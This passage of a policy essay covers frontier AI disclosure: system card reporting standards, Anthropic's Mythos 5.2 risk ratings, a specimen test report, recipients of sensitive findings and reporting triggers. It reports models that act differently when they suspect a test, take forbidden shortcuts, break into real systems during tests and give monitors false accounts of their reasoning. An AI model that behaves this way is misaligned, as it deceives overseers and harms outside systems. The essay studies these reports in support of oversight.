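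Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports and to Anthropic's report on Claude 4. All three came out before the standard did, so the results show what developers reported without being prompted by it. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 were met fully. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, the Claude report at most 11 of 23, and the o3 report 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

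The three companies' reports often had different gaps. On the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and only the other two gave human scores, so each company could have improved its report by adding what a rival had included. But none of the three provided a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concrete conditions under which its conclusion would have been wrong.

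### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's documents of autumn 2026 are far more open about doubt, but the last of those gaps remains. The company's system card for Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which people worked for up to 16 hours with the model's help, some on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people on the bacteriophage problem, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model.

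Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its second biological threshold, CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that a model crosses this threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, a reader can't tell whether 3 out of 10 is far below the threshold or just under it, or whether the next model could score 6 and still pass. The participants' opinions don't settle the matter either, because people can misjudge what they would have managed alone, so an uplift trial would be better evidence.

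The system card also includes an outside assessment and a note on who wrote it. METR (2026) worked without payment and drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and said that this judgment rested mainly on one research task and information from Anthropic. It was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR also dated its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and said that it had tested an early snapshot. It directed readers to a newer assessment with much more inside information.

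That newer assessment shows why a range matters. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had supported its low assessment partly by noting that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. If both figures measure the same thing, a developer that published only the central estimate could say it was still below two, even though the upper end of the range is well above two. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold in this area.

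The rating that attracted most attention was "low", for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour that the developer did not intend). In its report on Mythos Preview in the spring, Anthropic had called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to "low" in August and kept it there for Mythos 5.2. The system card for the 5.1 models attributes the August change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating therefore combines how large Anthropic thinks the risk is with how sure it is. A developer might raise its rating because it had discovered a new danger, or because it had become less certain while its best guess stayed the same.

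The reasoning behind the rating is easier to examine than the rating itself. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight claims and grades many of them in words. One claim is that undetected, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Of the four arguments for this claim, two support a rating of "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion is stronger than any single argument for it. That can be sound if the arguments are largely independent, because weaker arguments can then add up to a stronger case. But one of the four rests on the company's alignment tests, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

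Mythos 5.2 made that possibility more pressing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during automated behaviour tests and scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model took the situation for a test. A score of 6 or higher means that this suspicion appeared to influence a real choice, and 43 percent of transcripts reached it, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic admits that suspicion of being tested makes Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

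The admission is useful, but a reader can't do much with it because, as cheema objects, the card gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If the effect is tiny, "low" stands. If it is large and makes the model behave better, the model behaves better in the tests than it does for customers.

The effect can be measured, at least roughly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 percent against 53). This was a couple of days' work in a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.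 Even so, a fivefold difference is too large to leave out of a risk rating. A developer could run its own tests with and without such cues and publish the difference next to the headline result.

### A specimen entry

Phrases like "no evidence" are common in the summaries of these documents. For example, Anthropic wrote of Opus 5.5's cyber abilities, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." The value of such a sentence depends on how thoroughly someone looked for those capabilities.

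Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an unusually full account of a search. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model broke into real systems during a test, and found three. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. This result deserves more trust than a bare "found no others" would, because readers know what the search covered.

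The same can be done for a capability. Suppose that a developer tests a fictional model, Larkspur 2, and it fails in all 20 trials. The bare version of the entry might read:

> We found no evidence that Larkspur 2 can take over a company network without human help.

A fuller version might read:

> Larkspur 2 took over none of 20 simulated company networks, with one attempt at each. If the attempts were independent and the networks are typical of small companies, its success rate could be as high as 14 percent (95 percent upper bound). In four attempts it gained control of a second machine before it stalled. We tested the snapshot of 3 March with safeguards off. The release version had nine more days of training, and we have not compared the two. Two engineers spent three weeks on prompts and tools. Each attempt had a budget of $40, and six attempts used it up. Five professional security testers,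 with eight hours for each network, took over 13 of the 20. We did not test larger budgets, repeated attempts at the same network, guidance from a person, or networks whose staff watch for intruders. We expect the first three to raise the success rate and the last to lower it. Before the test, we told an independent evaluator that one success would lead to a larger test, and that three would lead us to treat the model as having this capability. We will repeat the test with a budget of $1,000 per attempt by 1 June.

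For example, a security manager at a group of hospitals must decide whether to separate the medical devices from the office network this year or wait for a scheduled upgrade. Separating them now costs an extra $50,000. A break-in would cost $2 million, and she expects one attack of this kind before the upgrade, so acting now is worth the money if the attack has more than a 2.5 percent chance of success.

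The bare entry sounds like a chance of zero, so she waits. After reading the fuller entry, she brings the work forward because the test gives her no reason to wait. The 14 percent is the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, not a forecast, and 2.5 percent is well below it. Six attempts stopped because the money ran out, and an attacker could spend more than $40. Skilled people broke into most of the same networks, so the task is clearly possible. To reassure her, the test would have needed 119 failures in a row, on networks like hers and with a realistic budget, which would have brought the upper bound below 2.5 percent.

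The extra detail matters most to people whom a rare success would harm. It wouldn't change the decision of a security firm that wants a model to do its routine network tests. The firm would reject Larkspur 2 after reading either version, because even a 14 percent success rate is far too low.

### The boilerplate objection

A report made up of entries like this gets long, and a long report may go unread. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages. *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, a LessWrong post by someone who reviews each of these documents, admits to skipping various parts. A second problem is that lawyers can easily add general warnings, and a developer that lists every conceivable unknown can later point to the list whatever goes wrong. Readers learn to ignore such passages and so miss the one sentence in them that matters.

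The objection is right about sentences that would be equally true of any other model. The August risk report warns that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". That's a fair point about the science, but it gives no reason to treat this model differently from the last one. The system card for the 5.1 models has a more specific entry. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. A reader learns which question is open, why, and what a better test would need. METR (2026) was just as specific about Mythos 5. After running the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR said it could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities without more hard tasks.

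McCaslin and colleagues tried to design STREAM so that reports could not satisfy it with boilerplate. They replaced vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how the test came about, with concrete ones, such as whether it gives the question-writers' experience in the field.

A developer can list up front only the unknowns that could change someone's decision, each with the evidence that would resolve it, and move the rest to an appendix. It can also mark which questions from the previous report's list it has since answered. If the same unknown appears word for word in three reports in a row, readers can reasonably ask whether anyone is working on it.

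These habits reduce how much a busy reader has to read, but they don't shorten the document. STREAM even encourages longer reports, since it gives credit only for information in the report itself, so that nobody has to look for it elsewhere. Most people will therefore still learn about system cards from specialists who read them closely, and those specialists need the long version. Mowshowitz, for example, could ask about the missing biology threshold only because Anthropic had published enough of its reasoning for a reader to notice the gap.

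### Whether candour is punished

A developer might also worry, with some reason, that its admissions will be used against it while a rival that admits nothing escapes criticism. When Anthropic moved its alignment rating from "very low" to "low", Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) put rising risk in the headline. A higher rating is a legitimate story, and the article did report that the new rating was still low and attributed the change to recent incidents. But a reader who saw only the headline would not learn that the company had mainly become less sure. Similarly, cheema could criticise Anthropic's figures on test awareness because Anthropic had published them.

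Systematic comparisons can have the same bias. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available because some other companies had published no report on their leading model or too little to compare. Their results therefore show missed criteria only for developers that were among the most open.

Developers can help prevent misleading headlines by reporting their best estimate separately from their confidence, so that journalists can see which of the two has changed. Journalists are less likely to misreport "Our central estimate is unchanged, but we can no longer exclude a risk three times as large" than a change in the adjective used to describe the risk. Requiring every developer to fill in the same fields also helps, because an empty field looks worse than an honest "we did not test this", and companies no longer gain an advantage by staying silent.

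Hiding doubts can also do a developer more harm than admitting them. McCaslin and colleagues recall the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. In a milder case, Anthropic was gathering material to share with METR when it found the transcripts that its first scan had missed, so it could report the fourth incident itself. Had METR or a victim found it first, the July account of three incidents would have looked like concealment. This argument persuades only developers that expect outsiders to find out eventually, because one that expects no outside check has much less to lose by writing only "no evidence".

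## How to decide who is told what

The security manager in the Larkspur 2 example needed the number of trials, the budget and the results of the human professionals, but not the prompts that got the model onto a second machine. Those prompts would help an attacker, and government testers might need them to repeat the result. A developer therefore has to decide, for each piece of information, who could do good with it and how much it would help someone who meant harm.

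### What each recipient can do

Publishing is the only way for a developer to reach people it doesn't know are at risk. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A water utility that has never dealt with an AI company could act on that warning. Voters and journalists can also press a company or a legislature to change course, but only over risks they have heard of.

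Safety agencies, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, can compare models from different companies. A developer that finds a worrying ability in its own model can't test its rivals' unreleased models for it, but an agency may be able to. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) suggests that governments order tests of models trained on a similar scale to find out how widespread the ability is.

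Intelligence agencies can investigate whether a foreign government has the same capability or is trying to steal it, and they may have rare expertise. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. But an agency that breaks codes has a conflict of interest, because it may prefer to exploit a weakness it could help fix.

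Rival developers can check their own models for the same ability and copy safeguards that work. They also have different blind spots. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that such exchanges were hard to arrange because companies feared losing intellectual property and didn't know whether sharing test results would break antitrust law.

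Businesses that build on a model can restrict what people can do with their products, and they can watch for misuse among their customers, whom the developer may never see. Other firms control a step that an attacker needs. Cloud providers can refuse to host a model, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences.

Independent researchers can check a developer's claims without having a stake in them, though some claims are much easier to check than others. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview helped find, one on shortened AES and one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weakened version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the keys. The AES speed-up is harder to check. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, a computer-checked proof can help in such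 cases, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

### When there is a reason to withhold

The most serious reason to withhold information is that it would help attackers. This reason applies when the information would save them work before defenders can respond. Working exploit code for an unpatched flaw clearly would, while a score on a set of hacking tasks usually wouldn't. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders can get ahead of a dangerous capability only if attackers don't yet know it exists or can't get a model that has it.

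If software maintainers are working on a patch, the developer can delay publication until they finish. If no fix is in sight, as with instructions for making a pathogen, waiting doesn't make publication safer, so the developer should leave the details out for good and show them in confidence to someone who can verify the claim. Anthropic didn't need to do either for the attacks on HAWK and AES, because they affected no system in production.

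A developer can also warn the public about a capability while limiting who can use it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned a broad release but would at first give the most powerful cyber capabilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). People who run networks could prepare for such a model before most attackers could use it.

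Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a rival could copy, but a weak reason to withhold safety test results, which show what a model can do without showing how to build it. Developers can usually redact the trade secrets and share the rest. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an incident report that describes the hazardous use but leaves out the model's design, data and computing power. A regulator that needs the redacted details can receive them in confidence if it can keep them secure. Companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they worried about leaks from organisations with weaker security than their own.

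Some information is hard to classify. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully both protects the public and improves the product. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but don't propose a precise boundary. One workable rule is to share what a safeguard does and how well it works, but withhold the training method unless another developer needs it to prevent serious harm.

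The third reason to withhold a result is that announcing a breakthrough shows competitors the goal is within reach, and they may cut their testing short to catch up. This concern is strongest before release, because afterward competitors can measure the model's capabilities themselves and the developer's silence no longer slows them down. The evidence for the effect is thin, and Kolt and colleagues expect mandatory reporting of safety tests to discourage racing. Concern about rivals is also the easiest reason to abuse, because it applies to every impressive result. A developer that relies on it can still give a safety agency the full results, publish only whether the model crossed a threshold, and set a date for releasing the scores.

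Companies also keep quiet to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. These motives don't justify withholding anything from a government, but a disclosure rule has to allow for them. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less thoroughly. They suggest a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability that arises from reporting, and anonymous versions of reports for rivals and outside experts. Anonymity may not last among a handful of companies, since readers can sometimes identify the developer from the tests it ran.

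### Two proposals from 2024

Kolt and colleagues sort information into three categories and assign recipients to each. Details of development and deployment, such as current training runs and planned uses, go only to governments. Governments, other developers and independent experts receive information about risks and harms, including test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. They also receive information about mitigations, which range from technical safeguards to staff screening.

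To receive any information, a government body must be able to protect it, understand it, act on it and stay independent. Kolt and colleagues call this combination a new "muscle" that governments still have to develop. They also suggest sending different material to different agencies, so that a biosecurity agency, for example, gets the reports on biology. A company could then tell some officials about a dangerous capability without telling every agency in the scheme.

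Developers receive information only if they contribute some themselves, which rewards participation. If participation is voluntary, developers could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. If the law requires it, the government could punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Reciprocity creates a problem that the proposal doesn't resolve. A careless company that stays outside the scheme won't hear about a danger that its own model may share, even though the public would benefit if it did. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every developer that might be affected, and reciprocity should apply only to the routine exchange of methods and results. The scheme also leaves out the public and the businesses that build on models, so it can supplement published system cards but not replace them.

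O'Brien and colleagues focus on what happens when someone discovers a dual-use capability, one that could help both attackers and defenders. They adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a cybersecurity practice in which the people who can fix a flaw learn about it before the public does. They revised their version through interviews with 66 experts from governments, industry, universities and civil society.

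The process has three roles. A finder, who may work for the developer, a government or an outside evaluator, reports the capability to a coordinator. The coordinator, preferably an office in the US government, judges how urgent the report is and passes it to defenders, the organisations that can reduce the harm. For a biological threat, these might include the health department and DNA manufacturers. If a model might escape control, the developer itself may have to act first.

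In their worked example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the agency that protects civilian networks. CISA repeats the test and warns the National Security Council while the company tightens its security. Agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws so that operators can patch them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

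This is a favourable case because the ability to find the flaws also helps to fix them. A model that can design a dangerous pathogen doesn't necessarily help anyone to make a vaccine in time, so early warning may help defenders less. The example also assumes that people who discover a dangerous capability will report it. In 2024 they had good reasons not to. No office clearly had the job of receiving voluntary reports, employees had no whistleblower protection, and a tester who got a model to work out nuclear secrets might have broken the law by doing so.

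The two proposals work best together. Fixed categories suit routine reports, because companies know in advance what they must send and to whom. A coordinator is more useful for an unexpected finding that fits no category or needs a response from an unusual group of organisations.

Governments and companies have since adopted parts of both. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which both proposals took as a starting point, required developers of the largest models to report test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some states and the European Union now have their own reporting requirements. Companies have also privately reported discoveries to the NSA and CAISI. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders can't see who else receives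 the companies' reports or how officials decide what to do with them.

### The cryptography case of December 2026

The most important report known to have gone through this channel came in the second half of 2026. By VandeHei's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. Two days after his article, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was contesting such accounts, so exactly what it asked for remains in dispute.

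The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when CISA, the NSA and the White House's cyber office announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day.

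On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They wrote in a joint statement that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. Both had moved up the upgrade of their own systems, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027.

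Withholding the method was the right decision. Much of the internet depends on the older cryptography, replacing it will take time, and nobody needs to know how an attack works to install the replacement. The companies' upgrade date is also more informative than most descriptions of the risk, because it shows how much people who know the details are willing to spend to reduce it.

The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. An operator who can't replace everything at once needs to know where to start. Officials may also have revealed some of the names indirectly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the guidance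 singled out and inferred that the secret might be a way to break widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. A hostile government could follow the same reasoning, so officials who want to hide an algorithm's name also have to make their advice broad enough not to reveal it. If Valsorda's inference is correct, withholding the name did little to hinder skilled attackers and left ordinary operators unsure what to replace first.

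The agencies also contradicted each other in tone. A separate NSA notice of 2 December called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) says Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint statement. The two can both be true, because military secrets may have to stay secret for decades, and an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decode them later. A distant threat to most people can therefore be a pressing one for the military, but ordinary readers couldn't be expected to know that. Rumours spread, and some people claimed that AI had "cracked" encryption, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, considers false on the available evidence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi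 and Kay, 2026) reported that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets. One agreed summary, with a sentence on who should worry and how soon, would have prevented some of this without helping an attacker.

The reported request for a pause raises the separate question of whether researchers should make such discoveries at all. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slower research. Shafi Goldwasser received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that modern cryptography is strong largely because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If cautious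 laboratories stop looking, a less cautious one may find the weakness first and tell no one. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third group could do the same.

On the other hand, pausing research prevents the theft of results that it would have produced. This argument is strongest for new attacks on the old cryptography. Operators already know that they should replace it, so another attack would mainly give them a reason to hurry, while adding to what a thief could take. The argument is much weaker for research on the replacements, because finding a flaw in the post-quantum standards now may spare operators a second upgrade. Anthropic published research of this kind on 30 November, on the lattice mathematics behind some of the new standards. In Goldwasser's assessment, the proposed attack would need a quantum computer with astronomical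 resources to threaten systems in use, so publication gave attackers little. A short pause on attacking the old systems would therefore set defenders back far less than a general pause on cryptographic research, and Goldwasser's argument applies mainly to a general pause.

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects that a small circle made these decisions. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have sworn secrecy and would lose access if they spoke. NIST published only a brief statement that named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private findings. The public therefore depended on the NSA for technical information, even though many cryptographers distrust the agency. Nobody outside it can tell whether it already knew of the weaknesses and was using them. Soghoian wants people from outside the national security agencies to take part in decisions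 to keep such flaws secret.

His proposal is compatible with keeping the method secret. The government could show the findings to a few independent cryptographers, as Kolt and colleagues recommend for domain experts, and let them publish a short statement on whether the official summary is fair. The experts would need permission to disagree in public, because their endorsement would mean little if they weren't free to refuse it. The companies could also set a date for reviewing the secrecy, so it doesn't continue by default after most operators have upgraded.

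### Matching information to recipients

The table below extends Kolt and colleagues' categories to the public, intelligence agencies and businesses. "In confidence" means the recipient must be able to keep the information secure and may not pass it on. Independent researchers get confidential material only if the developer or a government has vetted them.

| Information | Public | Safety agencies | Intelligence agencies | Rival developers | Businesses that build on the model or run affected systems | Independent researchers |
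|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and open questions | Yes, without dangerous details | In full | If they bear on national security | Public version, plus test methods in exchange for their own | Public version, plus results for their kind of use | Public version, or in full in confidence |
| Existence of a dangerous capability | Summary with advice, delayed if the news itself would help attackers | At once | At once, if it bears on national security | Urgent warning, even to those that share nothing | Early warning with advice | In confidence, to check the summary |
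| Methods of attack | After a fix, or never if none is possible | In confidence | In confidence, if they can help defend against it | Only what they need to test their own models | Only what they need to make a fix | In confidence, to check the claim |
| Safeguards | Summary of what they do and how well they work | In full | If theft or foreign misuse is a concern | In confidence, so that they can copy them | What they must add themselves | Access for testing |
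| Incidents and near misses | Summary | In full | If they bear on national security | Anonymous version | At once, if affected | Anonymous version |
| Architecture, training data and training methods | No | In confidence, where needed to judge a risk | Only to protect against theft | No | No | No, unless a specific check requires it |

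## When to disclose, and what to say about unreleased models

A developer's promise to immediately tell a safety agency about any dangerous capability it finds does little good if the developer can choose when to look. A disclosure rule therefore needs a trigger, an event or date that obliges the developer to report. Developers may train, test and use a model for months before customers see it, and some models never reach customers, so the choice of trigger can determine whether outsiders learn of a danger in time to act.

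### Seven triggers for one model

Suppose that the developer of the fictional Larkspur 2 starts training a successor, Larkspur 3, on 5 January and finishes on 30 March. On 10 April a test shows that Larkspur 3 can take over company networks. On 20 April engineers start using it to write training code for the next model. On 12 June Larkspur 3 gets out of a test environment and reaches another company's server. The developer releases Larkspur 3 on 1 September.

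| Trigger | Date of the report | What the developer can report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 5 January | Computing power, purpose, security plans | Nobody knows the model's abilities yet |
| End of training | 30 March | Training methods, plans for testing | Training often continues in small steps, so the end is hard to fix |
| Test result | 10 April | The ability and the test that revealed it | A developer that doesn't test has nothing to report |
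| First internal use | 20 April | Test results, planned tasks, safeguards | Use may start with a few people and spread gradually |
| Incident | 12 June | What went wrong and whom it affected | The harm may already have happened |
| Fixed interval (end of each quarter) | 30 June, as the March report comes too early for test results | Everything since the last report | News can be almost three months old |
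| Release | 1 September | Full results, safeguards for customers | The company has already used the model for 19 weeks |

If companies report when they start training a model, officials know which companies to watch. In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed mandatory reports on the development of frontier models and on computing clusters. The proposal also covered the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices to develop weapons (Insurance Journal, 2024). Officials would have needed the test results as well, because they can't work out what a model will be able to do from the size of its training run.

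Requiring disclosure based on test results reveals the most important findings early. Because developers could avoid this requirement by testing less, lawmakers can also require certain tests before a model's first internal use, and a report whatever the outcome. First internal use is a sensible deadline because the model then begins to affect real systems, including the code that will train its successor.

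### What a delay costs

At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. Over $t$ months it therefore grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/3.6}.$$

If the trend holds, the length of tasks that the best models can handle grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and about 10 in a year. If officials read in January that these models handle tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, the true figure will be about 48 hours in April and 270 hours the following January. If a company also needs six weeks to prepare each quarterly report, its data will be four and a half months old when the next report replaces them, and the true figure will be 2.4 times the reported one.

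These figures describe a trend across many models, but a single company's models improve in jumps. A developer that starts using a much stronger model the day after a quarterly report could leave officials unaware of it for nearly three months. A 1.8-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean the danger has grown 1.8-fold. The danger may hardly have changed, or the model may have crossed the one threshold that matters.

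Even a short delay in disclosure can do harm if something goes wrong. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill, offered developers protection from some lawsuits in exchange for disclosure, and gave them up to 30 days after a release to make it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised on the bill, tentatively endorsed it but warned that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by only about 20 percent in that time. The more serious problem is that people could be using a faulty model for a month before its developer had to explain what it knew about the model.

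### Why release is a poor trigger

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. Anthropic once proposed legally requiring companies to publish one when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability to an existing one. This timing works if companies release their best models soon after training them.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account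 of it. Employees and outside researchers were debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. Both replies are about the companies' conduct and don't describe their models' capabilities.

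The Axios account relies on anonymous sources and gives no test scores, so readers can't tell how large the gap is. There is little doubt that a gap exists, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But a mathematical proof is poor evidence of how well the model could break into a bank's computers or help a novice grow a virus. A report when the model was first used internally could have given officials test results on those questions.

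If companies don't release their best models, a rule that requires reports only at release will produce none on those models. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The pause is a sensible precaution that gives the company more time to work on safeguards, but under such a rule it would also delay the system card.

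Unreleased models can also harm outsiders, including companies that aren't the developer's customers. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026 were unreleased, and OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills at the time. A system card at release would have come too late to warn Hugging Face, and a report at first internal use might have too, since the harm occurred during a test. Before such a test, a developer could tell a safety agency how it will keep the model away from outside systems. Incident reports are also limited, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models had for months had access to what amounted to a shared message board during training.

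In April 2026, Anthropic instead published the hacking results of Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the public. Scientific American reported that the company considered it too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Network operators got the same kind of early warning they later got about OpenAI's Astra. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

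Some researchers were wary of announcements like this, and critics accused Anthropic of overstating what its systems can do. A company that praises a model nobody else can use gets publicity without the usual check by thousands of users. The British AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview partly answered that criticism, and such tests matter more for an unreleased model than for one anybody can try.

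### What to report about models in internal use

Before Anthropic published those results, its staff had used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of the model's development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for developers to answer about such use. Some laws already require reports on internal use but, as the paper points out, leave open much of what the reports should contain.

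Internal deployment usually means using a model that only its developer can access. Charnock and colleagues instead say that a company deploys a model internally if it uses the model for "privileged tasks", which materially shape its research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Examples of these tasks are writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. The researchers reserve the term "unreleased models" for those available only, or almost only, to the developer. It is especially hard for outsiders to judge what a thief could do with these models.

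The definition affects how long a reporting duty lasts. If the duty covers only unreleased models, it ends on the day of release, even if the company still uses the model to build its successor. Under the broader definition, the duty continues in that case. It also covers an old model that the company starts using for sensitive work, but not one used only to help staff with their email.

Charnock and colleagues' questions fall into four categories. The capability questions ask how the internal model is related to the public ones, where it is much stronger, and how it scores on a few public benchmarks of AI research and software engineering. They also ask what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to models doing privileged tasks. A rising share could be a sign that the company is handing more of its research to AI. But publishing the figure might reveal a new model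 well before release, or push rivals to automate faster. The researchers therefore suggest publishing a rough summary and giving sensitive figures to auditors or regulators in confidence. They acknowledge that their suggested benchmarks may be close to saturation, so the question about where the model is much stronger may be more informative than the scores.

The questions about usage cover the model's tasks, how long it works without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A regulator can use the answers to estimate how far a mistake might spread. If a model puts a flaw into the training code and nobody reads the change, the next model may inherit the problem. Companies may fear that the answers will reveal their working methods or worry regulators. Keeping public summaries general can protect the methods.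 Charnock and colleagues concede that nothing can fully remove the risk of worrying regulators, but argue that companies benefit from finding a dangerous practice before it causes an incident.

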